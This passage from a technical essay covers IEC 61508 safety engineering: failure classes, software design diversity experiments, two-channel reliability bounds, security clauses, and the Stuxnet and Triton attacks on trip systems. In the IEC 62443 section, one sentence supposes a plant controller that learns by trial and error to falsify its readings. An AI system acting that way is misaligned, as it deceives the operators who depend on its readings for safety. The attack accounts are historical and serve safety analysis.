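Two notes matter most for how engineers use these definitions. Note 2 to clause 3.6.5 makes predictability a major difference between the classes. Engineers can estimate the rate of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not the rate of systematic failures, because they can't easily predict the events that cause those. Note 4 to clause 3.6.6 sorts all failures in a safety-related system into these two classes. On Ladkin's reading, any failure that isn't a random hardware failure is systematic. Deliberately closing the isolation valve then counts as a systematic failure by default,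 because no hardware has degraded.

Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, objected to both definitions within hours. She pointed out that when stray radiation flips a bit in a computer's memory, the event is physically random, but nobody would normally call it degradation. She also asked how anyone could eliminate a failure by documenting it. The second objection is easy to answer. If a maintenance manual gives the wrong calibration value, it causes a failure each time a technician follows it, and correcting the manual stops that. The first objection identifies a real gap, because Note 4 would make the flipped bit systematic, although no one made a mistake and engineers can measure how often it happens.

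### What each class requires

For random hardware failures, the engineer compares the PFDavg, or the hourly failure rate for a continuous function, with the SIL band. The standard also sets architectural constraints, which cap the SIL an engineer can claim for a given amount of redundancy, regardless of the calculation. The cap usually depends on the safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are either harmless or detected in time by self-tests. For a microprocessor-based transmitter with a fraction between 60 and 90 percent, the cap is SIL 1 for a single unit and SIL 2 for a group that can tolerate one failure, such as 2oo3. The calculation for independent failures put the vessel's three transmitters in SIL 4, so the cap can be well below the calculated SIL. An alternative route uses good field data instead of the safe failure fraction.

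For systematic failures, the standard prescribes a safety lifecycle of 16 phases instead of a calculation. The first five phases cover analysis, from the initial concept to the safety requirements. The next eight cover design and construction, and the last three cover operation, modification and decommissioning. Specifying the system and changing a running plant are therefore separate jobs, each with its own checks. These two jobs correspond to the two largest categories in HSE's review.

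For these phases, the standard's tables list the techniques it recommends or highly recommends at each SIL. For software testing at SIL 2, it highly recommends tests that execute every statement, and at SIL 3 tests that take every branch. At SIL 4 it adds tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Carrone says the SIL defines the rigour of the development process.

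An element developed this way receives a systematic capability (SC) rating, from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses the confidence that it is free enough of systematic faults for a given SIL. The element with the lowest SC normally limits the SIL of the whole function. A vessel trip with an SC 3 logic solver and SC 2 transmitters can reach at most SIL 2, however low its PFDavg.

The one way to raise the limit is to combine two elements. According to design guidance from Microchip, a semiconductor manufacturer, Part 2 of the standard lets the designer credit two elements of SC N with SC N+1 in combination if they are sufficiently independent. They should work by different approaches and use different technologies. They should also share no part or service whose failure could endanger both, and no operating, maintenance or test procedure. Two SC 2 elements can thus reach SC 3, but the designer may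 not combine that result with another pair to reach SC 4. Microchip's shorthand for the rule, "SIL2 + SIL2 = SIL3", is misleading because the hardware of the combined function still has to meet the SIL 3 probability by its own calculation.

Three identical SC 2 transmitters on the vessel gain nothing from this rule because they share a design. A pressure transmitter paired with a device of a different make and operating principle might qualify. The credit is modest, corresponding to a factor of ten in failure probability, whereas full independence between two elements that each failed once in 100 demands would give a factor of 100. The actual gain from using two different designs has to be measured by experiment, and researchers had been studying it since the mid-1980s.

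### How much does good process prove?

Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that a SIL comes with a reliability requirement, which the software must inherit, yet the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets it. Following the recommended methods is enough. An annex on statistical evaluation covers software that already has a record of use, but they consider it sparse and sometimes misleading.

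The aviation industry made a similar choice. Its 1992 software guidelines, DO-178B, set no numerical limit on software errors, on the grounds that no available method gave trustworthy results at the required level. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for very reliable software, but he sees no evidence that it is sufficient. Few developers have published how reliable the programs built by a particular process are in operation, and even a good record would show only their average reliability.

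He and Strigini had already quantified this. If a development method has produced n systems that all met their target, and nothing else is known about the method, a simple statistical model gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next system will also meet its target. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 92 percent. Reaching 99 percent takes 98 successes in a row, and even that assumes that the new system resembles the old ones.

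In defence of the standard, a system can be reliable even if nobody can prove it in advance. Littlewood points to civil aircraft whose service records later supported their makers' claims. He contrasts them with the Ariane 5, whose engineers he considers no less competent. A disciplined process probably removes many faults, particularly the specification errors in HSE's review. SC 3 therefore records what the developers did, and anyone who reads it as a failure probability is adding an assumption that nobody has tested well.

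### Does "random" mean random?

The word "random" has also caused confusion. According to Ladkin, the standard uses it only in the phrase "random hardware failure", where it means that "your kit breaks" rather than what statisticians mean by it. On his view, the engineer only has to establish whether hardware degraded, not whether the failure was truly random.

That clarifies the vocabulary, but the definition still depends on statistics. Note 2 assumes that engineers can predict the rate of hardware failures, an empirical claim that may be false. Failure rates for the Norwegian shutdown valves differed sixfold between facilities, which shows that a predicted rate can be far from the actual rate at a single plant.

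Some engineers doubt that many failures belong in the hardware class. *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, goes through the ways a chip fails and finds a preventable cause for almost every one. A wider metal track would have survived, and better screening at the factory would have caught the weak part. If too high a voltage destroyed the chip, either the maker's documentation was inadequate or the customer ignored it.

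Thomas makes a related argument about process plants in *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*. He sits on the committees for IEC 61508 and for IEC 61511, its version for the process industries. A device rated for 150 degrees Fahrenheit might be installed where the temperature is normally about 100, then fail on a day when it reaches 145. The failure looks random because the device was within its rating, but it also looks systematic because a more careful specification would have left a larger margin. Thomas thinks either label is defensible and the choice matters little. Engineers should instead ask whether they can feasibly remove the cause.

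Analog Devices replies that IEC 61508 has measures against both classes, so a team that applies all of them is covered wherever the boundary lies. Another reply is statistical. A cause that someone could have prevented in hindsight can still make different units fail at unrelated times. When it does, a count of past failures helps to forecast future ones. Voting also helps, provided the cause doesn't affect neighbouring channels together.

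The label does matter when it determines which failures go into the calculation. According to Thomas, manufacturers and certifiers often classify plugged tubing, corrosion, freezing and vibration as systematic and leave them out of the failure rates on a device's certificate, so the certified rates are often a tenth of those that plants see in service. He wants PFDavg to include such failures, because inadequate frost protection, for example, makes a transmitter fail more often but not every time. A rate would be pointless for an undersized actuator that can never close its valve. Thomas's proposal works for faults that have already produced failures that can be counted, but it can't supply a rate for an undiscovered mistake in a new design.

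### Deterministic faults, random demands

Littlewood's objection is more fundamental. He argues that probability applies to systematic failures even though they are deterministic. In his view, the word "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure. If a program fails on a certain input, it will fail on that input every time until someone corrects the program. But nobody knows when such an input will next arrive, so the failures occur at uncertain times, just as the failures of worn-out transmitters do. Butler and Finelli likewise describe software as a fixed program that receives a random stream of inputs.

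Suppose the vessel's logic solver has a bug that makes it miss the trip whenever two transmitters pass 12 bar within the same hundredth of a second. Nothing about the bug is random. If one pressure rise in a thousand happens to have that timing, the trip's probability of failure on demand from this cause is 0.001. In general, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs on which the program fails:

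p = Σ P(d), over every input d that the program gets wrong

The best defence of the standard is that Note 2 already allows for most of this. According to the note, engineers can't accurately quantify systematic failures, which is compatible with a probability that exists but that nobody knows. To find p from the formula, an engineer would need a list of the inputs that the program gets wrong, and anyone who had the list would fix the program instead. The remaining option is to test with representative demands, and Littlewood's own figures show how quickly that becomes impractical. The two sides still disagree about what to do for an ordinary trip at SIL 1 to SIL 3, where a few thousand simulated demands would be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood think such a demonstration should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done it adequately.

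In Littlewood's account, p is a property of the program and its stream of demands together. The logic solver's bug gives a p of 0.001 only as long as the timing of a pressure rise is unrelated to the bug. If something in the plant made two transmitters pass 12 bar at the same instant, the same software would fail at nearly every demand. Ladkin and Littlewood mention a similar case in a footnote on the hidden maintenance mode, in which a malicious insider who knew the right combination of inputs could keep the software out of action almost continually.

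## From 1985: what differently designed channels can achieve

Three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so voting among them doesn't help on an input that the program gets wrong. One remedy is to have separate teams solve the same problem and compare their answers. The research review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who advocated using two human computers. In the late 1970s, Algirdas Avizienis and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed it into N-version programming. N teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating, all N versions run on every input, and a voter passes on the majority's answer.

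Advocates hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently. If they did, two programs that each fail on one demand in 1,000 would fail together on one in a million. Showing that a program meets the one-in-1,000 target takes 4,600 simulated demands, but showing one in a million directly would take 4.6 million. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions a suggestion to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. By then, pairs of programs were already controlling the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed.

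### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence. Nine students at a university in Virginia and eighteen at one in Irvine, California, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The problem came from an aerospace company, and an earlier experiment had exposed the ambiguities in its specification. The students were not to discuss the work with each other, and they sent their questions by email.

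Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. These tests differed for each program, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared their 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure. The researchers estimated that a million such inputs corresponded to about twenty years of operation.

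Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. The average failure probability was 0.0007. From the 27 failure counts one can calculate how often several versions should have failed on the same input if their failures were independent:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs predicted by independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
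| Exactly two | 126 | 551 |
| Three or more | about 0.5 | 704 |
| Total | 127 | 1,255 |

On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once. Versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99 percent confidence.

Individual pairs could do much worse than the overall result. One Virginia version failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine version on 936. If their failures were independent, they should have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. Shared teachers or conversations between students at the same university cannot explain the result, because every common fault in the preliminary analysis affected versions from both universities.

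Some programmers had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the second case. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but can go wrong when the computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

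Voting still improved reliability. In a later paper, the researchers give an average failure probability of 0.00004 for groups of three, about 18 times better than the average single version. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.000001, more than 600 times better than the average single version. Littlewood and colleagues point out, however, that some groups voting two out of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also report a 1985 experiment with commercial programmers, in which a second version masked about 70 percent of the first one's failures.

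### The dispute with UCLA

Avizienis and three of his former students attacked the experiment in a series of papers and talks. After nearly five years, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said they had obtained different results at UCLA, where six teams had written a flight-control program in six languages and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults can't show whether versions fail independently. Many joint failures in their own experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs, but affected the same inputs. UCLA had published no failure rates for its six versions and had not tested them for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate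 results, which in Knight and Leveson's view left the teams little room to differ.

Another complaint was that students had written the programs casually and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. But UCLA had also used students, and Knight and Leveson's versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published rates. Knight and Leveson's students had also tested their programs before submitting them. More testing might not have helped, because Leveson and another colleague found in an experiment with eight versions that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused joint failures, perhaps because the people who write the tests overlook the same cases as the programmers.

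Mark Joseph objected that versions failing in different ways should not count as a failure of the whole system, because a voter can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it produces no result when one is needed. The objection hardly matters for a trip, because its output is either "trip" or "don't trip", so two programs that miss the same demand always give the same wrong answer.

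The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a NASA study in which teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a program, using a method close to UCLA's. The researchers, who included John Kelly, one of the critics, also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The average version failed on 0.6% of the inputs, and the average group of three failed on 0.02%, about one-thirtieth as many.

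Knight and Leveson tested one problem, with programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and drew a narrow conclusion. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems if the safety calculation assumed independent failures, but they didn't claim that the technique was useless. The critics never produced data against that advice.

### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, had already offered a theoretical explanation. It starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x. If a very large number of teams wrote the program, θ(x) would be the fraction whose version fails on x.

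Two teams that have no contact are two independent draws from this population. For any given x, the probability that both versions fail is therefore θ(x)². To find the probability for the next demand, whatever it turns out to be, one averages over all inputs, weighting each by how often it occurs:

P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(both versions fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The last step follows from the definition of variance. The term (E[θ])² is the result that independence would give, and the variance is the error in assuming independence. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. In any realistic problem, then, two versions will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicated. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to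 fail too.

Suppose that in 99 of every 100 pressure rises in the vessel, every team's trip software works. In the remaining one, a transmitter's signal is already out of range when the pressure starts to climb, and a fifth of all teams would have written software that mishandles this. So θ is 0 for 99 percent of demands and 0.2 for 1 percent:

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004

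(E[θ])² = 0.002² = 0.000004

Var(θ) = 0.0004 − 0.000004 = 0.000396

Adding a second version in a 1oo2 arrangement makes the software 5 times more reliable, but it would be 500 times more reliable if the versions failed independently. Nearly all of the joint failure probability comes from the variance. Once one version has failed, the other has a 0.0004/0.002, or 0.2, chance of failing on the same demand, which has much the same effect as a beta factor of 20 percent.

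Making every version more reliable doesn't make the versions independent, since a few hard inputs can still account for most of the remaining failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs, but in their model it takes seventeen versions to reach that level. If 60 percent of teams would get an input wrong, adding versions to a majority vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win on that input. A 1oo2 trip doesn't have this problem, because a second version can't stop the first from tripping.

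The model describes the average over all pairs of versions that teams might have written. A particular pair might share all of its faults or none. No one can measure θ for a new project either, since that would require many versions of the same program. The model therefore shows why an engineer can't multiply two failure probabilities, but it gives no replacement figure for a particular pair. To get one, the engineer has to test the two versions together, which again takes 4.6 million demands for a target of one in a million.

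Littlewood and colleagues extend the warning to channels that measure different quantities. If one channel on the vessel measured pressure and the other temperature, their sensors would be less likely to break down from the same physical cause, but the people who programmed the channels might still find the same situations hard.

### Forcing the designs apart

A project manager can also make the teams work differently, for instance by giving them different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Methods A and B each have their own difficulty function, and the probability that both versions fail becomes:

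P(both fail) = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard with one method tend to be easy with the other, in which case the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the vessel example, suppose that another 1 percent of pressure rises are unusually fast. Teams using method A still mishandle an out-of-range signal with probability 0.2, but they never mishandle a fast rise. Teams using method B mishandle an out-of-range signal with probability 0.05 and a fast rise with probability 0.15. A single version built by either method has a failure probability of 0.002. One version from each method would fail together on 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0001 of demands. This is a quarter of the rate for two versions built by method A, but still 25 times the rate expected if the versions failed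 independently. If method B's teams never mishandled an out-of-range signal, the two versions would never fail together, and the covariance would be −0.000003.

It is doubtful that real methods differ this much. The correlation Littlewood and Miller calculated from Knight and Leveson's data was positive. They found a negative correlation in an experiment where researchers had deliberately planted faults, but according to the 2001 review, that case is rather contrived and there is no way to justify assuming a negative value for a real system.

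A weaker conclusion holds for 1oo2 systems. A mixed pair is at least as good as the average of the two unmixed pairs, because θA × θB is never larger than the average of θA² and θB². It can still be worse than two versions by method A if method B is much poorer. For 2oo3 voting, which the vessel uses, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule, and one can construct examples in which mixing methods makes the group less reliable.

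Even identical copies of a program can survive some software faults if they run under slightly different conditions. The computer maker Tandem ran two copies of its software on loosely linked machines. The pair survived 82 percent of the failures caused by software, because the second machine was rarely in exactly the same state as the first. The benefit depends heavily on the fault. When researchers took the versions from Knight and Leveson's experiment and repeated failed inputs with small changes, some faults never made the program fail again, while others made it fail 99 percent of the time.

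Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether differently designed software is worthwhile. Airbus used it in the A320, although the aircraft's certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. This is a serious drawback, because specification was the largest category in HSE's review of incidents, and separate teams can't correct a mistake in a specification they all follow.

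The other obstacle was cost, since writing N versions cost roughly N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one language model writes all the versions, they may well fail on the same inputs, and extra versions would then add little.

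### A channel simple enough to be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found a case in which multiplication is valid. Channel A is complicated and presumably contains faults, but engineers can estimate how often it fails on demand. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no design faults. On the vessel, A could be the logic solver with its software, and B could be a pressure switch and a relay that cut the power to the shutdown valve at 13 bar.

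A channel is perfect in this sense if its design will never make it fail on any demand. If B is perfect, the two channels can't both fail. They can fail together only if B is imperfect and A fails. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. Whether B is perfect was settled when its designers finished their work, and it has no influence on which demand comes next. For a known failure probability of A, the two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

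P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is one chance in ten that B is imperfect, the pair fails on at most one demand in 10,000. This limit holds even if some demands are harder than others, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

The drawback is that the claim about B is much stricter. A channel that fails on only one demand in a million is excellent by the usual measure but still imperfect. Claiming a 0.1 probability of imperfection therefore requires 90 percent confidence that B has no design fault at all, not even one that would almost never cause a failure.

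The bound also requires that either channel be able to bring the equipment to a safe state by itself, as Littlewood and Rushby specify, so it doesn't apply to a 2oo2 vote in which A can block B. It covers only the two channels, so a shutdown valve they share needs its own calculation. Perfection concerns only design, so engineers still need a failure rate for wear in the relay. They must also judge B against what the vessel needs, because a relay that exactly follows a specification of 13 bar is not perfect if the vessel can hold only 12.

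Uncertainty about the two numbers causes a further difficulty, which Littlewood and Povyakalo address in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the designers understood the plant well or badly. If they understood it well, A's failure probability is 0.001 and B's probability of imperfection is 0.02. If they understood it badly, the figures are 0.01 and 0.2. Multiplying the two averages gives about 0.0006, but averaging the two products gives about 0.001. The results differ because the same misunderstanding would make both channels worse, so there is again covariance, this time in the assessor's beliefs about the channels.

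Littlewood and Rushby base the claim of possible perfection on extreme simplicity and extensive analysis. One person can check every contact in a small relay circuit, and a tester can try all the input combinations if there are only a few dozen. A mathematical proof can show that a short program meets its specification, but doubts remain about the specification, the proof and the tools that turn the code into a running program. The main protection system at Sizewell B is far too complex for such analysis, so it could serve as channel A but hardly as channel B.

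None of this evidence gives a probability directly, but one could estimate it from the record of similar channels. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method that has had only successes, eight flawless channels in a row would give a 90 percent probability that the next is flawless too. Years of service without a failure don't prove that a channel was flawless, though, because a rare fault may not have caused a failure yet. And a single failure traced to B's design would disprove the claim that the design is perfect.

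Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, consider a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". If B, when nearly perfect, fails on at most one demand in a million, the bound rises by at most 0.000001, and A's failure probability is multiplied only by the chance that B is worse than that.

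## From 2010: deliberate attacks on trip systems and how the standards respond

The models of diverse channels treat some demands as harder than others but assume that nobody deliberately chooses the hard ones. The second edition of IEC 61508, published on 30 April 2010, was the first to consider that an attacker might. Less than two months later, antivirus researchers discovered Stuxnet, the first known malware built to damage industrial equipment.

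### "Shall" and "should"

Clause 7.4.2.3 of the 2010 edition requires ("shall") engineers to determine the hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". If they find that malevolent or unauthorised action is reasonably foreseeable and amounts to a security threat, the clause recommends ("should") that they carry out a security threats analysis. If they have identified threats, clause 7.5.2.2 recommends that they also analyse the system's vulnerabilities in order to specify security requirements. Both clauses refer to IEC 62443, a separate series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, for guidance on how to do this.

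The hazard analysis for the pressure vessel therefore has to consider that someone might close the isolation valves on purpose, but the standard doesn't require locks on them. Ladkin (2017), in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, searched the standard for other references to security and found few. Part 2, on hardware, has none, and Part 3, on software, only calls for a product's safety manual to describe any security measures its maker has taken.

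IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, is stricter. Clause 8.2.4 of its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of the trip system. The assessment must describe the devices it covers, the threats that could exploit their vulnerabilities, the consequences and likelihood of the resulting events, and the measures taken against them. It must also determine what additional risk reduction the plant needs. Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design with the necessary resilience against the risks identified. Other clauses require access protection for the trip's program, bypasses and voting. Under these clauses, staff may enable or disable write access only through a documented procedure with safeguards such as authentication. The pack of standards that IEC (2026) sells still contains the 2016 edition, with an amendment from 2017.

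Ladkin compared both standards with ten kinds of vulnerability that the London institute Chatham House had recorded at nuclear power stations. For example, operators charged their phones from USB ports in the control room, and some devices still had their factory passwords. In 1992, a maintenance contractor working remotely loaded malware into a plant's control system through a protected connection. Ladkin judges that the two standards aren't enough to eliminate any of the ten. Even IEC 61511 gives no guidance on who should have access. A plant might give access to its security guards, who patrol in pairs so that each can watch the other, but a guard standing next to a colleague at a keyboard can't necessarily see what the colleague is doing.

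He leaves the arguments for the ten individual cases as an exercise for the reader, and his verdict is somewhat harsh on IEC 61511. In a worked example in Part 2 of that standard, neither the control system nor the trip system is connected to the internet or a telephone line, and this isolation would have stopped the contractor's malware. However, the example is guidance, so a plant can comply without following it. His criticism of IEC 61508 is hard to answer, because an engineer can follow both of its security clauses without taking any specific step against an attacker.

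The gap matters because an intrusion can undermine a safety analysis. According to Ladkin, an intruder can create a hazard, make an existing one more frequent, or stop the safety function from working. If the vessel's analysis assumed one demand a year but an intruder raises the pressure every day, the low-demand SIL bands no longer apply, even though the intruder has not touched the trip.

### Grading the attacker

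IEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2019), a technical report on using IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together, takes its definition of an attack from IEC 62443. An attack comes from an "intelligent threat" and is a deliberate attempt to evade a system's security services and violate its security policy. There is no failure rate for such an event, so IEC 62443 grades protection by the kind of attacker it should withstand. Part 3-3 of the series, from 2013, sets out four security levels (SLs):

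| Level | Violation to withstand | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| SL 2 | intentional | simple | low | generic | low |
| SL 3 | intentional | sophisticated | moderate | specific to control systems | moderate |
| SL 4 | intentional | sophisticated | extended | specific to control systems | high |

To use the scale, an engineer divides the plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs and sets a target level for each. The vessel's logic solver might be in its own zone at SL 3, and the ordinary control system in another at SL 2. The standard lists the measures for each level. For example, SL 1 requires human users to identify themselves, and SL 2 requires each user to do so individually. SL 3 adds a second proof of identity for anyone connecting from an untrusted network, and SL 4 extends this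 to every network.

Security levels (SLs) are numbered from 1 to 4, like safety integrity levels (SILs), but the two scales work differently. SIL 3 allows a tenth of the failures that SIL 2 does. Nobody can say how many fewer attacks succeed at SL 3 than at SL 2, and an engineer can't multiply the levels of two zones to find the chance that an attacker gets through both. A security level has more in common with systematic capability (SC), since it records that the designers have taken the measures on a list. IEC 62443 defines defence in depth as layers of protection intended to prevent an attack or at least delay it.

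The series also defines an inside attack, in which an "entity" with legitimate access to a system uses it in a way nobody approved. An entity need not be a person, so the definition could cover the vessel's controller. But an attack must also be deliberate, and a controller that learned by trial and error to falsify its readings may not have done so deliberately.

### Can an attack have a probability?

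Clause 8.2.4 of IEC 61511 asks for the likelihood of an attack. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that engineers have no business supplying one. He describes five levels through which a weakness becomes dangerous:

1. Nobody knows about the weakness.
2. Someone knows about it, but no method of exploiting it is known.
3. A working method exists.
4. There is also a way to get it into the particular system.
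5. Someone has installed it there, and it only has to run.

The timing bug in the vessel's logic solver makes it miss one pressure rise in a thousand. That figure still holds after someone has found the bug, but not once someone who can make two transmitters pass 12 bar at the same instant decides to do it. That decision may come overnight, without any change to the plant. Ladkin imagines an attacker who has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to wreck something, and no engineering method can estimate how often that happens.

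The scale ends at level 3 for weaknesses that can be exploited through a system's ordinary inputs, such as the timing bug, because exploiting them does not require installing anything.

Ladkin proposes to combine the level with the severity of the harm and leave out probability. His scale shows clearly what an attacker still lacks, but an assessor will often not know the level. Attackers keep their methods secret, so a weakness that the assessor puts at level 2 may be at level 3, and nobody can rate an individual weakness at level 1, because rating it requires knowing about it. The scale also doesn't help a plant manager decide whether to spend money on network security or on a second shutdown valve. A common unit such as probability would allow that comparison, which is presumably why clause 8.2.4 calls for a likelihood.

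### Replayed readings at Natanz

Stuxnet infected the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), an analysis by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, an early version attacked the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. The malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and the pressure rose, so the plant looked normal to the operators. The effect was the same as when gas is trapped behind a closed isolation valve. The plant's control network had no connection to the outside, and Ladkin repeats the usual supposition that an employee plugged in an infected USB stick.

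### The refinery shutdowns of 2017

In the summer of 2017, the safety controllers at a refinery shut the plant down twice although no process condition required it. The refinery was in Saudi Arabia, according to press reports. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that the plant attributed the first shutdown, in June, to a mechanical fault and called in investigators only after the second, in August, so an adversarial failure was mistaken for a random hardware failure for about two months.

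The investigators found that an intruder had reached the engineering workstation, the computer staff use to program the controllers. FireEye, an American security company whose Mandiant unit worked on the response, published an analysis in December 2017 and named the malware Triton. Another security company, Dragos, called it Trisis. Triton was the first publicly known malware written to attack a safety instrumented system.

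In March 2022, the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. It alleges that he and others broke into the refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed Triton on safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. According to the department, they designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, but it caused a fault that led the controllers to trigger the two emergency shutdowns. The US Treasury had imposed sanctions on the institute in 2020. Gladkikh has not stood trial, so his role remains an allegation, though the findings about the malware don't depend on it.

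The controllers were from Schneider's Triconex line. Each has three identical main processors that run the same trip program in parallel and vote two out of three. This voting protects against wear, as it does for the vessel's transmitters.

However, an engineer sends a new program once, from one workstation, and the controller loads it into all three processors. The processors must run the same program, since otherwise their outputs would differ. A malicious change takes the same route, so a single change alters all three votes. The beta factor for such a change is 1, as it is for any fault in identical software.

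Triplication helped expose the attack. FireEye found that the controllers had shut the plant down after a check showed that the program code in their redundant processors didn't match. But this check compares the copies only with each other, not with the program the engineers meant to install, so three matching copies of a malicious program would have passed. The owners were alerted because a programming error by the attackers triggered the shutdown. FireEye judged, with moderate confidence, that the attackers stopped the plant by accident while they were still developing the ability to cause physical damage.

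Malware of this kind does little harm by itself, because a trip system doesn't run the process. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, pointed this out in its analysis and warned that combining such malware with an attack on the process could be very damaging. An attacker who controls both the trip system and the process can disable the trip and then create the demand, so an estimate like the vessel's 200 years no longer applies.

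A simpler defence was also missing. A Triconex controller has a key switch that blocks reprogramming in its normal running position, but someone at the refinery had left it in the position that allows reprogramming. A plant that followed the clause on write access in the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 should have noticed this, so the clause might have helped here. FireEye later reported that the intruders spent almost a year in the company's networks before they reached the engineering workstation. A yearly proof test during that period would have correctly found the trip system in working order, because the intruders had not yet touched it.

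### The third edition

IEC has been revising IEC 61508, and by its own account the new edition changes little about security. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025) is the draft of Part 1 that national committees voted on that spring. It requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant phases of the lifecycle. It has no binding requirements on malevolent action beyond that analysis, and it expressly excludes precautions against unauthorised persons who might damage the safety system. One sentence in the draft's scope goes further and calls it "essential" to take protective measures in every relevant phase once an assessment has identified a foreseeable security risk. The scope statement in IEC's 2026 entry under the same title omits that sentence.

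Under the draft, an engineer can still claim the target failure probability for a safety function if the design meets all the standard's requirements. Those requirements leave out most of the defence against attack, so an engineer could claim the SIL 2 failure probability for the vessel's trip without anyone having shown that an intruder can't switch it off.

Leaving security to IEC 62443 makes sense because methods of attack change much faster than IEC 61508, which was last revised in 2010, and few safety engineers are experts on networks. But safety and security engineers then have to rely on each other's work where the two disciplines meet. IEC's 2019 technical report defines a "security environment" as an area in which all relevant security countermeasures are "in place and effective". A safety calculation is sound inside such an area. At the refinery the countermeasures were not effective,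 and the formula for PFDavg has no term for ineffective countermeasures.

The draft also adds a statement of how far the standard applies to artificial intelligence. It does this through three "software technology classes", an idea that appears in an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024).

| Class | Meaning in TR 5469 | Treatment in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
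| I | Engineers can develop and review the technology under existing safety standards | The standard applies |
| II | Existing standards fall short, but engineers can identify further methods that close the gap | The standard applies together with ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | Engineers can't identify such methods | A note says only that SILs can apply to the hardware that runs the software |

Neither the new edition nor TS 22440, on which the draft standard's rule for class II depends, has been published. IEC lists Part 1 as still in development, with the final vote closing on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition. TS 22440 seems to be further behind. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

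### AI on the other side of the trip

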